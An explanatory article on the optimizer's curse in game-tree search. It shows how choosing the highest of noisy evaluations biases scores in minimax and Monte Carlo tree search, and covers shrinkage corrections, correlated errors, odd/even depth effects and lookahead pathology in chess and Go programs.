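# Optimistic bias from choosing the highest of many noisy evaluations in game-tree search

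## How a game program scores moves by looking ahead

Game-tree search is the standard way for a computer to choose a move in a board game such as chess or Go. The program works out which positions its moves could lead to, scores each one, and plays the move with the best score. Because it can rarely follow a game to the end, most of the scores are estimates that contain errors.

A chess program has thirty legal moves and scores the position after each one from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Twenty-nine of the scores lie between −0.1 and +0.1, and the thirtieth is +0.4. The thirtieth move may be good, or the program may have misjudged the resulting position, but a program that picks the highest score will play it either way. This rule favours overrated moves over underrated ones, because a mistakenly high score makes a move more likely to be chosen. As a result, the option with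 the highest estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

### Positions, scores and errors

A game tree shows every way a game can continue from a given position. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put the number of branches per position at about 35 in chess and 180 in Go. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, therefore produces about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and over a billion in Go. Because the tree grows so quickly, the program has to stop somewhere, and the positions where it stops are called leaves.

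At a leaf the program calls its evaluator, which assigns a score to a position without further search. Evaluators come in three main kinds. The first, used in classical chess programs, is a formula written by hand by experts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluator in the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish, which multiplied features such as material, pawn structure and king safety by fixed weights and added up the results. Stockfish's designers trusted this sum only in quiet positions, so the program first played out any pending captures and checks. The second kind is the random playout, in which the program makes random legal moves for both sides until the game ends and uses the result as the score. The third is the value network, a neural network that takes a position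 and outputs a score.

All of them are judged against the position's true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A position is a true win for the player to move if at least one move keeps the win, and a true loss if every move loses. Nobody knows the true value of most chess and Go positions, so researchers need a substitute. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used the evaluation from a Stockfish search 20 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), and acknowledged that this is not ideal.

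The evaluation error is the evaluator's score minus the true value. A drawn position has a true value of 0, so if it scores +0.4, the error is +0.4. Errors that average to zero over many positions are noise, and a nonzero average is bias. An evaluator with errors of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 on three positions is noisy but unbiased on that small set. If the errors were +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, it would have a bias of +0.2.

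Both playouts and value networks can be wrong even when they work as intended. The result of a single playout depends largely on luck. Averaging many playouts from the same position removes the luck, but it gives the expected result of random play, which can be far from the true value. If only one of Black's 35 replies refutes White's attack, for example, random play will usually miss it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero's value network to predict the outcomes of games that AlphaZero played against itself. Even perfect predictions of those games would differ from the true value wherever AlphaZero played badly. A network also gives the same output for the same input, so evaluating a position again does not reduce the error.

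Theoretical work often models the score as the true value plus a random number from a bell curve. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested this model in chess. They sampled about 100,000 positions ten plies into games played with random moves, and as many again from games with strong play, and compared Stockfish's score without any lookahead to its evaluation after a 20-ply search. The scores of winning and losing positions overlapped, particularly in the games with strong play, and did not follow a bell curve. One reason to expect this is that scores are limited to the range from −1 to +1, so the error is never positive for a won position, whose true value is +1, and never negative for a lost one, whose true value is −1. A score can therefore be too high by more than 1 only when the position is lost.

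### Minimax search

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. The program looks two plies ahead and scores the six leaves from White's viewpoint. The table shows the scores for this invented example, along with the true values, which the program does not have.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
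| A | second | +0.3 | +1 | −0.7 |
| B | first | −0.8 | −1 | +0.2 |
| B | second | +0.3 | +1 | −0.7 |
| C | first | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | second | +0.1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Minimax search assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself. After A, Black will choose the reply with the lower score for White, so A is worth −0.1. Likewise, B is worth −0.8 and C is worth +0.1. White then plays C, the highest-scoring of the three, and reports a score of +0.1, slightly better than even.

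The same calculation on the true values gives 0 for A and −1 for both B and C, so by choosing C, White turned a draw into a loss. The six errors add up to zero, so on this tree the evaluator has noise but no bias. The mistake comes from a single leaf, Black's second reply to C, whose score was 1.1 too high and was passed up to the root unchanged.

The rule that turns the scores of a position's successors into a score for the position itself is a backup. Minimax uses a max backup, meaning that the position receives the score of the successor that is best for the player to move. It may look as though White's choices call for a maximum and Black's for a minimum, but programmers usually avoid this by scoring each position from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. After C, Black sees −0.2 and −0.1, takes the higher, and White reverses the sign to get +0.1. In symbols, with $s_a$ for the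 position after move $a$,

$$V(s) = \max_a \left(-V(s_a)\right).$$

This convention, negamax, matters for studying bias as well as for writing code, because a score that is too high is always too high for the player choosing the move. Choosing among noisy scores therefore raises the same problem for Black as for White.

Practical programs add alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. Once the program has scored A at −0.1 and found a reply to B worth −0.8, it can skip Black's other reply to B. Pruning doesn't change the value at the root, so it doesn't remove errors in the leaves that determine that value. Pruning and fast handwritten evaluators together allow very large searches. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report 70 million positions per second for Stockfish, compared with 80 thousand for AlphaZero.

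### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero searches fewer positions because it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom, and separately Kocsis and Szepesvári, proposed for Go in 2006. According to Świechowski and colleagues, the method raised Go programs from an average to an advanced amateur level. The program grows its tree one position at a time and spends most of its effort on lines that look promising, instead of examining every line to a certain depth. Each round, or simulation, has four steps.

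1. **Select.** The program starts at the root and follows one move after another through the tree it has already stored, until it steps outside it.
2. **Expand.** It adds the new position to the tree as a leaf.
3. **Evaluate.** It obtains a score for the leaf from a playout or a value network, or uses the actual result if the game is over.
4. **Back up.** It passes the score back along the path to the root and updates the record of every move on the way, reversing the sign at each ply.

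For every move $a$ in every stored position $s$, the program keeps a visit count $N(s,a)$, the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and an average score $Q(s,a)$. When a new score $v$ arrives, the average becomes

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + v}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1.$$

In a mean backup, a move's score is the average of all the evaluations the program has made below it, including those of positions that were leaves early in the search but now have branches of their own.

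The selection step has to balance two aims. The program should follow moves with a high average, but it should also try moves about which it has little information. The program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced, picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

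The first term is the average score. The second is an exploration term, which shrinks as the search visits the move more often. $P(s,a)$ is the policy prior, the probability that a neural network gives to the move before any search, and the constant $c$ controls the amount of exploration. Older programs use a similar formula without the prior.

For example, let $c$ be 1, and let a position have two moves and 100 visits in total. The first move has an average of 0.20, a prior of 0.6 and 75 visits, so its total is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. The second has an average of 0.15, a prior of 0.4 and 25 visits, so its total is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and the program tries it. If the new leaf has a score of −0.37 for the player choosing here, the move's average falls from 0.15 to 0.13. With a mean backup, one leaf changes the result only slightly, whereas a single leaf determined the whole result in the minimax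 example. Later sections discuss how far this protects the program from errors.

A move without visits has no average, so the programmer must supply a starting value. AlphaGo Zero uses 0. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) counts such a move as a loss, −1, which makes the program slower to try moves that the prior does not favour.

Early programs of this type scored their leaves by random playouts. The first versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined playouts with a value network. AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts and relied on its network (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), and AlphaZero and its successors have kept that design. The search in *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) still uses playouts, but in the leading Go programs, the errors that matter have come from a network for almost a decade.

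When its time is up, the program chooses a move from its search records. For its strongest play, AlphaGo Zero picks the root move with the most visits. Other programs pick the move with the highest average, and *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) treats both rules as common. If one move has three visits and an average of 0.5, and another has 900 visits and an average of 0.2, the most-visits rule picks the second move. The highest-average rule picks the first, although an average of three noisy scores is a weak reason to play a move.

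### A wrong score and a wrong move

A search can return a score that is too high, and it can choose the wrong move. These errors often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose an evaluator rates every position 0.2 too high for White. Every score at the root is then 0.2 too high, but the order of the moves is unchanged, so minimax chooses the same move. Now suppose that White has two moves. One leads to a draw and scores 0, and the other wins by force but scores −0.1. The program plays the first and misses the win, even though the 0 it reports is the correct value of the move it played.

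The regret of a move is the true value lost by playing it instead of the best move. The reported score minus the true value of the chosen move equals the reported score minus the true value of the best move, plus the regret. In the minimax table, White reported +0.1 for a move with a true value of −1, so the score was 1.1 too high. The best move's true value was 0, so 0.1 of that error came from overestimating what White could achieve and 1.0 was regret. Studies that compare the score with the value of the chosen move will therefore find a larger bias than studies that compare it with the value of the position, which is the value of its best move, even for the same program.

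Whether accurate scores or good moves matter more depends on how the search is used. Scores matter to people who analyse games with an engine and to programs that use them to decide when to resign. AlphaGo Zero resigned when its scores fell below a threshold, which the developers set so that it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. Inflated scores would have kept it playing in lost positions, which would only have wasted time. In a match, only the moves count. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, which is good evidence that its moves were strong but very little evidence that its scores were accurate.

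Some errors in the scores put the choice of move at more risk than others. If every move in a position keeps the win, the program can misjudge them all and still keep the win. Nguyen and Ramanujan measured how often chess is this forgiving. They sampled positions that favoured the side to move and counted how many of the alternatives to a good move gave the advantage to the opponent. In about 40 to 50% of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives did. In most of the later positions, 36 plies into the game, either almost every alternative was a blunder or almost none was.

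## Why the highest of several noisy scores is too high

The optimizer's curse also occurs outside games. Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and described it for companies that choose among projects. An analyst studies each project for a limited time, estimates its value and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that, on average, the recommended project should be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Statisticians who analyse experiments call the same effect the winner's curse, a name from auctions and tenders. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid, for example, has often underestimated the cost. In a game program, the moves correspond to the projects and the evaluator to the analyst.

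### The proof

Suppose a position has $n$ moves with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, and the evaluator gives them the scores $V_1, \dots, V_n$. Each score is unbiased, meaning that $V_i$ would average out to $\mu_i$ if the program could draw the noise again many times. Let $b$ be the move with the highest true value and $k$ the move with the highest score. Then

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_k - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

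The first step holds because no move has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no move has a higher score than $k$. The right-hand side averages zero because the score of $b$ is unbiased, so the middle and left-hand terms each average zero or more. The highest score is therefore on average at least as high as the best true value, and the chosen move is on average worth no more than its score. The average error is zero only if the best move gets the highest score, or ties for it, every time.

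*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how firms pick the best of several tested products, derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about convex functions. The inequality implies that the average of the highest of several noisy scores is never below the highest of their averages.

Neither argument requires normally distributed errors, independent errors, or equal noise on every move. The three-term proof requires an unbiased score only for the truly best move. Games can break even this condition, because a winning move's score can never be too high, so the highest score may be too low when the best move wins. A program that picks the highest score when every move loses is picking the move with the largest error.

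### How large the effect is

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of exactly 0. The estimates are independent and follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is positive unless all three are negative, which happens one time in eight, and its average is 0.85. Since every option is worth 0, this is also the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the expected disappointment.

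For $n$ options of equal value, the average of the highest estimate is

$$m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x) \, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one estimate lies below $x$. The formula adds up, over all values $x$, the chance that one of the $n$ estimates is $x$ and the other $n-1$ are lower. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version for the second-highest estimate, the third-highest and so on.

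Perfect play gives each move a value of −1, 0 or +1, so a smoother reference helps in translating the result into win probabilities. In the invented examples in the rest of this section, a move's true value is the share of games a strong player would win after it, counting a draw as half a win. The last column of the table assumes that every move has a true value of 50% and that the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

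| Number of moves | Average highest error, in standard deviations | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 60.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% |

In a level chess position with 30 equally good moves, the program would on average report a 60% chance of winning. In a Go position with 100 such moves, it would report more than 62%. An average of 100 playouts also has five points of noise if each playout is equally likely to end in a win or a loss. With 400 playouts per move, the noise halves, and the overestimate for 30 moves falls from 10.2 points to 5.1.

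The bias grows more slowly as the number of moves increases. With normally distributed errors, going from 2 moves to 10 adds about as much bias as going from 10 to 100. If the errors have a fixed upper limit, the bias levels off, as in the formula Thrun and Schwartz derived for Q-learning with uniformly distributed errors, which a later section covers.

### Moves of different value

The bias is largest when the options have equal true values. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the decision maker will usually pick it, and that option's estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, again with noise of standard deviation 1.

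The figures Smith and Winkler printed in 2006 were wrong. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed the mistake, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them with larger ones and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation. The old figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes. A direct calculation shows that they match, to within about 0.01, the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The disappointment is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the chosen option, so it is approximately the old figure plus the regret, which is the difference in true value between the best option and the chosen one.

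| Gap $\Delta$ | Excess over the best option (2006 figures) | Regret (difference) | Expected disappointment (2007 figures) | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

As the gap widens, the disappointment falls steadily, while the regret rises until the gap is slightly smaller than the noise and then falls. At smaller gaps the program often picks the worse move but loses little by it, and at larger gaps it seldom picks the worse move. Nguyen and Ramanujan found that chess positions in which hardly any alternative is a blunder are common. These positions resemble the first row, where the score is too high but the chosen move is safe.

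### Errors that the moves have in common

So far the errors have been independent, which is unrealistic for a game program. An evaluator that overrates White's attack will do so after almost every White move. Smith and Winkler give a similar example, in which a company compares several ways to develop an oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil the field holds.

A simple example has two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average error of the higher estimate is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the decision maker always picks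 it.

For bell-curve errors the effect has a simple formula. Let every pair of errors have the same correlation $r$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Each error can then be split into a shared part and a separate part, a step that *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses for a problem in statistical testing:

$$V_i = \mu_i + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\, z_i\right).$$

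Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, and $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part $z_0$ raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has no influence on which is highest, and it averages to zero. Only the separate parts contribute to the bias. For moves of equal value, the average highest error is therefore

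$$\sigma \sqrt{1-r} \; m_n.$$

Owen and Steck (1962) derived the general relation between the correlated and independent cases in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, 71% of the bias remains, and with 0.9, 32% remains. In the example with 30 chess moves, this reduces the overestimate from 10.2 points to 7.2 and 3.2, respectively. Negative correlation increases the bias, but by at most 2% for 30 errors, because they cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

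Correlation also makes the better move easier to find, because it reduces the noise that differs between moves but leaves the gaps between their true values unchanged. For the three options above with a gap of 1, a correlation of 0.75 halves this noise, so the gap is twice as large as the noise. The probability of choosing the best option rises from 0.73 to 0.92, and the disappointment falls from 0.54 to about 0.1.

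The shared part of the error still makes the reported score wrong. In a single position, the program may overrate or underrate all its moves by 5 points, and comparing the moves will not reveal this.

### When the choice suffers as well

Choosing the move with the highest score can be the right policy even though the score is inflated. If all the scores are equally noisy and the program has no other reason to prefer one move to another, the move with the highest score has the highest expected true value. It will often be the wrong move, as the table of gaps shows, but no other rule based on the same scores does better on average. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions. Berman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulated experiments with two options. They recommend correcting the winner's estimate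 in several situations, but picking the highest raw average when the only goal is to minimize regret.

In Gelman's example of a decision tree, chance first determines which of several situations arises, and the decision maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Each choice may be sensible, but anyone who values the whole tree using the inflated estimates of the chosen options will overvalue it. Game-tree search uses scores in the same way when it backs them up.

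Picking the highest score can also lead to a worse choice when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those nine labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who picks the highest label takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, 5 fewer than the first box holds.

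A game program faces the same problem when it compares a quiet move with several sharp ones, because positions with many captures and threats are harder to evaluate. If the quiet move has a true value of 55% and noise of 2.5 points, and five sharp moves each have a true value of 50% and noise of 15 points, the program will play a sharp move about nine times in ten. It will report an average win probability of about 68%, although the moves it plays are worth little more than 50% on average. More sharp moves would increase the bias, because each one is another chance for a large error.

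### Shrinking the scores

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian method that combines each estimate with prior knowledge of the option before comparing the options. A prior, which is a probability distribution over the true values, represents this knowledge.

Suppose that the true values of the moves follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the score $V_i$ equals the true value plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value $\mu_i$, given the score, is proportional to

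$$\exp\left(-\frac{(V_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} - \frac{(\mu_i-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The first term penalizes true values far from the score, and the second penalizes those far from the prior mean. The result is another bell curve, and its centre is the value of $\mu_i$ that makes the total penalty smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{V_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{\mu_i-m}{\tau^2},$$

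and solving for $\mu_i$ gives the shrunken score

$$S_i = m + w_i\,(V_i - m), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is close to 1 when the score is precise and close to 0 when it is noisy, so noisier scores move further toward the prior mean. If all the scores are equally noisy, every move has the same weight. Shrinkage then lowers the highest score but leaves the order unchanged, so the move with the highest raw score still has the highest expected value.

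In the chess example, suppose the prior mean is 50% and the spread of true values is 5 points. The weight is 0.8 for the quiet move and 0.1 for the sharp ones. A quiet move that scores 55% shrinks to 54%, and a sharp move that scores 68% shrinks to 51.8%, so the program now plays the quiet move. A sharp move would have to score above 90% to be chosen instead.

The shrunken score of the chosen move is unbiased. $S_i$ is the average true value of move $i$ among all cases with the same set of scores. The program chooses using only the scores, so it chooses the same move in all these cases, and the average true value of that move is its shrunken score. This holds for every possible set of scores, so it also holds on average over all of them. A raw score is unbiased in a different sense, in that it averages to the true value when that value is fixed and the noise varies. This is of little help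 when choosing a move, because the program has the scores but not the true values.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a proof that the method also improves the choices. For any set of scores, the move with the highest shrunken score has by definition the highest expected true value, so on average no other choice can beat it. The article also explains how the raw scores can be biased and the shrunken ones not, even though a very wide prior makes the weights almost 1 and the two sets of scores almost equal. If the true values really were so widely spread, the gaps between the options would be far larger than the noise. The highest raw score would then almost always belong to the best option, so it would have little bias.

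### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee depends on a prior that matches the real distribution of true values, and a program's prior will never match it exactly. A prior that is too wide removes too little of the bias. If three moves have the same value but the prior has a spread as large as the noise, the weight on each score is one half, and the disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.42 instead of to zero. A wrong prior mean affects the noisiest scores most. With a weight of 0.1 on the score, a prior mean that is 10 points too high makes the shrunken score 9 points too high on average.

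*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinkage on simulated product trials, keeping only those whose estimated effect passed a threshold. With the correct prior, the shrunken estimates had errors centred on zero, while the raw estimates were too high. When the simulations had a higher real average effect but the prior mean stayed at zero, plain shrinkage pulled the estimates down too far. It also performed poorly when a few effects were far larger than a bell curve would predict, and in the most extreme cases it did worse than no correction.

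Many chess positions have one move that stands out. If 29 moves are roughly level and one wins the queen, a prior fitted to the 29 will treat most of the queen-winning move's high score as noise, so its corrected score will be too low. Berman and colleagues warn of the same downward bias when one option is far better than the rest. Mudd and colleagues address it by reducing the correction toward zero as estimates become more extreme. In 167 trials that Meta had run twice, their estimates were closer to the repeat results than those from plain shrinkage, which were closer than the raw estimates.

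This probably would not work as well in a game program. Letting extreme scores stand is sensible if the noise follows a bell curve, because an extreme score then most likely reflects a real difference. But Nguyen and Ramanujan found that the errors of a chess evaluator do not follow a bell curve. An unusually high score may come from a winning move, in which case it should stand, or from a serious misjudgement, in which case it should be shrunk. A program that shrinks its scores therefore needs an estimate of how often its evaluator makes large mistakes, and in which kinds of position.

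The bias can also be removed without a prior. The decision maker obtains two independent estimates of every option, chooses the option with the highest first estimate, and reports that option's second estimate. The second estimate did not influence the choice, so it is unbiased for the chosen option. The method loses accuracy because each step uses only half of the information, and van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, found that related methods can reduce their variance only at the risk of a large bias. With random playouts, a second independent estimate takes only more computing time. A program with a value network would need a second network whose errors differ from those of the first.

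## What minimax search does to evaluation errors

A program that looks several moves ahead chooses among noisy scores at every position in its tree, and about half of these choices are the opponent's. White's choices raise White's backed-up score and Black's lower it, so the errors partly cancel on the way to the root. The remaining bias depends mainly on which player chose last.

### Two players choosing in turn

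Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine leaves. Every true value is 0, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. After each of White's moves, Black picks the reply with the lowest score for White. The lowest of three such scores averages −0.85, the negative of Smith and Winkler's figure for the highest of three. White then picks the highest of the three backed-up scores, which raises the average only to −0.22. White's choice shifts the average less than Black's because the backed-up scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with 1 for the leaf scores.

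The exact figure follows from the probability that the root score lies below a given value $x$. With $\Phi(x)$ as the probability that a single leaf score lies below $x$, this is

$$G(x) = \left[1 - (1-\Phi(x))^3\right]^3.$$

The inner bracket is the probability that at least one of Black's three replies scores below $x$. White's score is below $x$ only if this happens for all three of White's moves. White's score averages −0.22. At $x = 0$ the formula gives 0.67, so White's score is too low in about two cases out of three.

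Searching further with three moves in every position gives the following averages at the root, from White's viewpoint.

| Depth in plies | Last player to choose | Average score at the root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | +0.85 |
| 2 | Black | −0.22 |
| 3 | White | +0.66 |
| 4 | Black | −0.34 |
| Very large, odd | White | +0.47 |
| Very large, even | Black | −0.47 |

The last two rows follow from applying the formula repeatedly. Two more plies turn a probability $p$ into $[1-(1-p)^3]^3$, which leaves $p$ unchanged at 0.318, lowers any smaller value and raises any larger one. So after many plies ending with Black's choice, the root score almost always lies close to −0.47, the value that 31.8% of the leaf scores fall below. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) tabulates this threshold probability for up to 50 moves per position. With 30 moves the threshold is 0.081,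 so the score settles 1.40 standard deviations from the true value.

### The odd and even effect

The bias favours the player who chooses last. If the program searches an odd number of plies, that is the player at the root, whose score is then too high. If the number is even, it is the opponent, and the root player's score is too low.

Kaindl's *Minimaxing* describes how chess programs usually search to one depth, then one ply deeper, and so on until time runs out. Their scores can therefore alternately rise and fall even when the deeper searches find nothing new in the position. In a level position with three moves available at every turn and an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a program would on average report a 53.3% chance of winning after three plies and 48.3% after four.

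These figures assume equal true values and independent errors, which is close to the worst case. If every pair of leaf errors has correlation $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, as it is for a single choice. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) note in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that an evaluator that misjudges a position will probably also misjudge the positions that follow it.

### The king-and-rook experiment

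In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko measured the bias in a real game, the chess endgame of king and rook against king. White has the rook and tries to force checkmate, while Black can at best draw. The endgame is small enough for a complete database of how many moves White needs to force checkmate if both sides play perfectly, and the experiment uses that number as the true value. The database covers 28,056 positions with Black to move, reduced by symmetry from more than 200,000 legal positions. In 25,233 of them, White needs between 1 and 16 moves. In the others, Black is already in checkmate or has a draw, by stalemate or by capturing the rook.

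Sadikov and colleagues turned the database into a faulty evaluator by adding random noise to every entry. They drew the noise from a bell curve with mean zero, using ten standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves. They then ran a minimax search from every position to every even depth from 2 to 32 plies. Searches this deep would normally take too much computation, but there were so few positions that they could store the results for one depth and use them as the leaf scores for the next. The search recognized stalemates and lost rooks but not checkmate, because a 32-ply search that recognized checkmate would have solved every position and left no errors to study.

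Black moved first in each of these searches and the depth was always even, so White always chose last. Lower scores are better for White, and a score is optimistic if it predicts checkmate too soon.

Searching hardly reduced the typical distance between the backed-up scores and the true values. With noise below 3 moves, this error fell slightly, stayed level or rose as the search went deeper. With more noise, it only rose.

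Without search, the average error was close to zero, as expected from symmetric noise. With search, the scores were strongly optimistic for White at every noise level, and the bias grew with the noise. Most of the bias appeared between depth 0 and depth 2, where White first chose among noisy scores. Sadikov and colleagues argue that Black's choice one ply higher cannot undo it, because most of the scores Black can choose from already contain the bias. White also has more moves to choose from in this endgame, up to 22 with a king and a rook, while Black's king has at most eight.

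Sadikov and colleagues then subtracted the average error from all the scores and measured the typical error again. It now fell sharply at first as depth increased. For noise below 3 moves, it then stayed roughly level, while for larger noise it later rose.

In the three-reply example, search makes the score less accurate but more informative. A single leaf score has a typical error of 1. The lowest of three has a bias of 0.85 and a spread of 0.75 around its own average. The squared error is the squared bias plus the squared spread, so the typical error is 1.13, which is worse than not searching. But if every move has the same bias, only the spread affects the choice, and it has fallen by a quarter.

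Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* gives a more general reason for the smaller spread. Suppose a position has two successors, one better than the other, and the player picks the higher score. If the better successor's score is too low, the other score may exceed it and bring the result back up. If the better successor's score is too high, the other score usually has no effect, because it would have to be even higher to change the result. Each further ply repeats this effect.

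The experiment also tested whether White's moves improved. White played out all 25,233 positions against a perfect defender, guided by the noisy scores and a rule against repeating positions. Sadikov and colleagues counted how many more moves White needed than with perfect play. With noise of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly without any search. With more noise, deeper search shortened the games up to a certain depth and then made little difference. With noise of 5 or 20 moves, White could not force checkmate within the required 50 moves at any search depth. The quality of play followed the bias-corrected error, not the raw error.

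Their explanation is that the bias acts roughly like a constant added to every score, which leaves the order of the moves unchanged. The experiment supports this explanation well for an endgame in which the program searches every line to the same depth. The experiment's noise was independent from one position to the next, so a real evaluator with errors of the same size would probably show less bias. But the noise also had the same spread in every position, whereas a real evaluator's errors may vary in size with the type of position.

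### When the shift changes the choice

The shift is harmless only if it is about the same for every move at the root. Games can break this condition in several ways, which the three-reply example can quantify.

The bias can differ between moves because they leave different numbers of replies. Suppose White searches two plies and all true values are again 0. A move that leaves Black three replies gets an average score of −0.85, and a move that leaves 30 replies gets −2.04. A check that leaves only one legal reply gets an average of 0, because Black has no choice. White therefore tends to prefer checks and other forcing moves, even though they are no better than the rest.

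Searching moves to different depths can also bias the comparison between them. If the program searches one move for two plies and another for three, Black chooses last after the first move and White chooses last after the second. Two equal moves then get average scores of −0.85 and +0.22, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Chess programs routinely create such gaps because they follow captures beyond the normal depth, and some capture sequences end after an odd number of plies and others after an even number. Sadikov and colleagues left the effect of mixing odd and even depths as an open question, which they considered especially interesting.

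Finished games cause a similar problem because their scores are exact. If White can force an immediate draw, that move scores exactly 0, while other drawn moves that lead to unfinished games score −0.85 on average after a two-ply search. The program will usually take the draw and give up the chance that Black makes a mistake. At an odd depth the unfinished games score too high, and the program will avoid the draw even when a draw would be a good result.

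### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Long before the king-and-rook experiment, researchers were studying whether minimax preserves the quality of an evaluator. In 1980 Beal built a simple mathematical model, intending to show that backed-up scores are more reliable than direct ones, but found that they were slightly less reliable. Nau had independently reached a similar result in his doctoral thesis the year before. Researchers call this lookahead pathology, meaning that searching deeper makes the choice of move worse as long as the search does not reach the end of the game.

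In the simplest models, every position is a win or a loss, and the evaluator is wrong about each one with the same probability $e$. Wilson and colleagues calculate how one ply of minimax changes this error probability when the player to move has a choice of two moves. The result depends on how many of those moves win.

| Winning moves | The backed-up result is wrong if | Probability | With $e$ = 10% |
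|---|---|---|---|
| Both | the evaluator misjudges both | $e^2$ | 1% |
| One | it misjudges only the winning one | $e(1-e)$ | 9% |
| None | it misjudges at least one | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 19% |

Search reduces the error in won positions and increases it in lost ones, where a single overrated move is enough to make the position look won. The error in lost positions grows with the number of moves. With 30 losing moves and an error rate of 1%, a lost position looks won 26% of the time.

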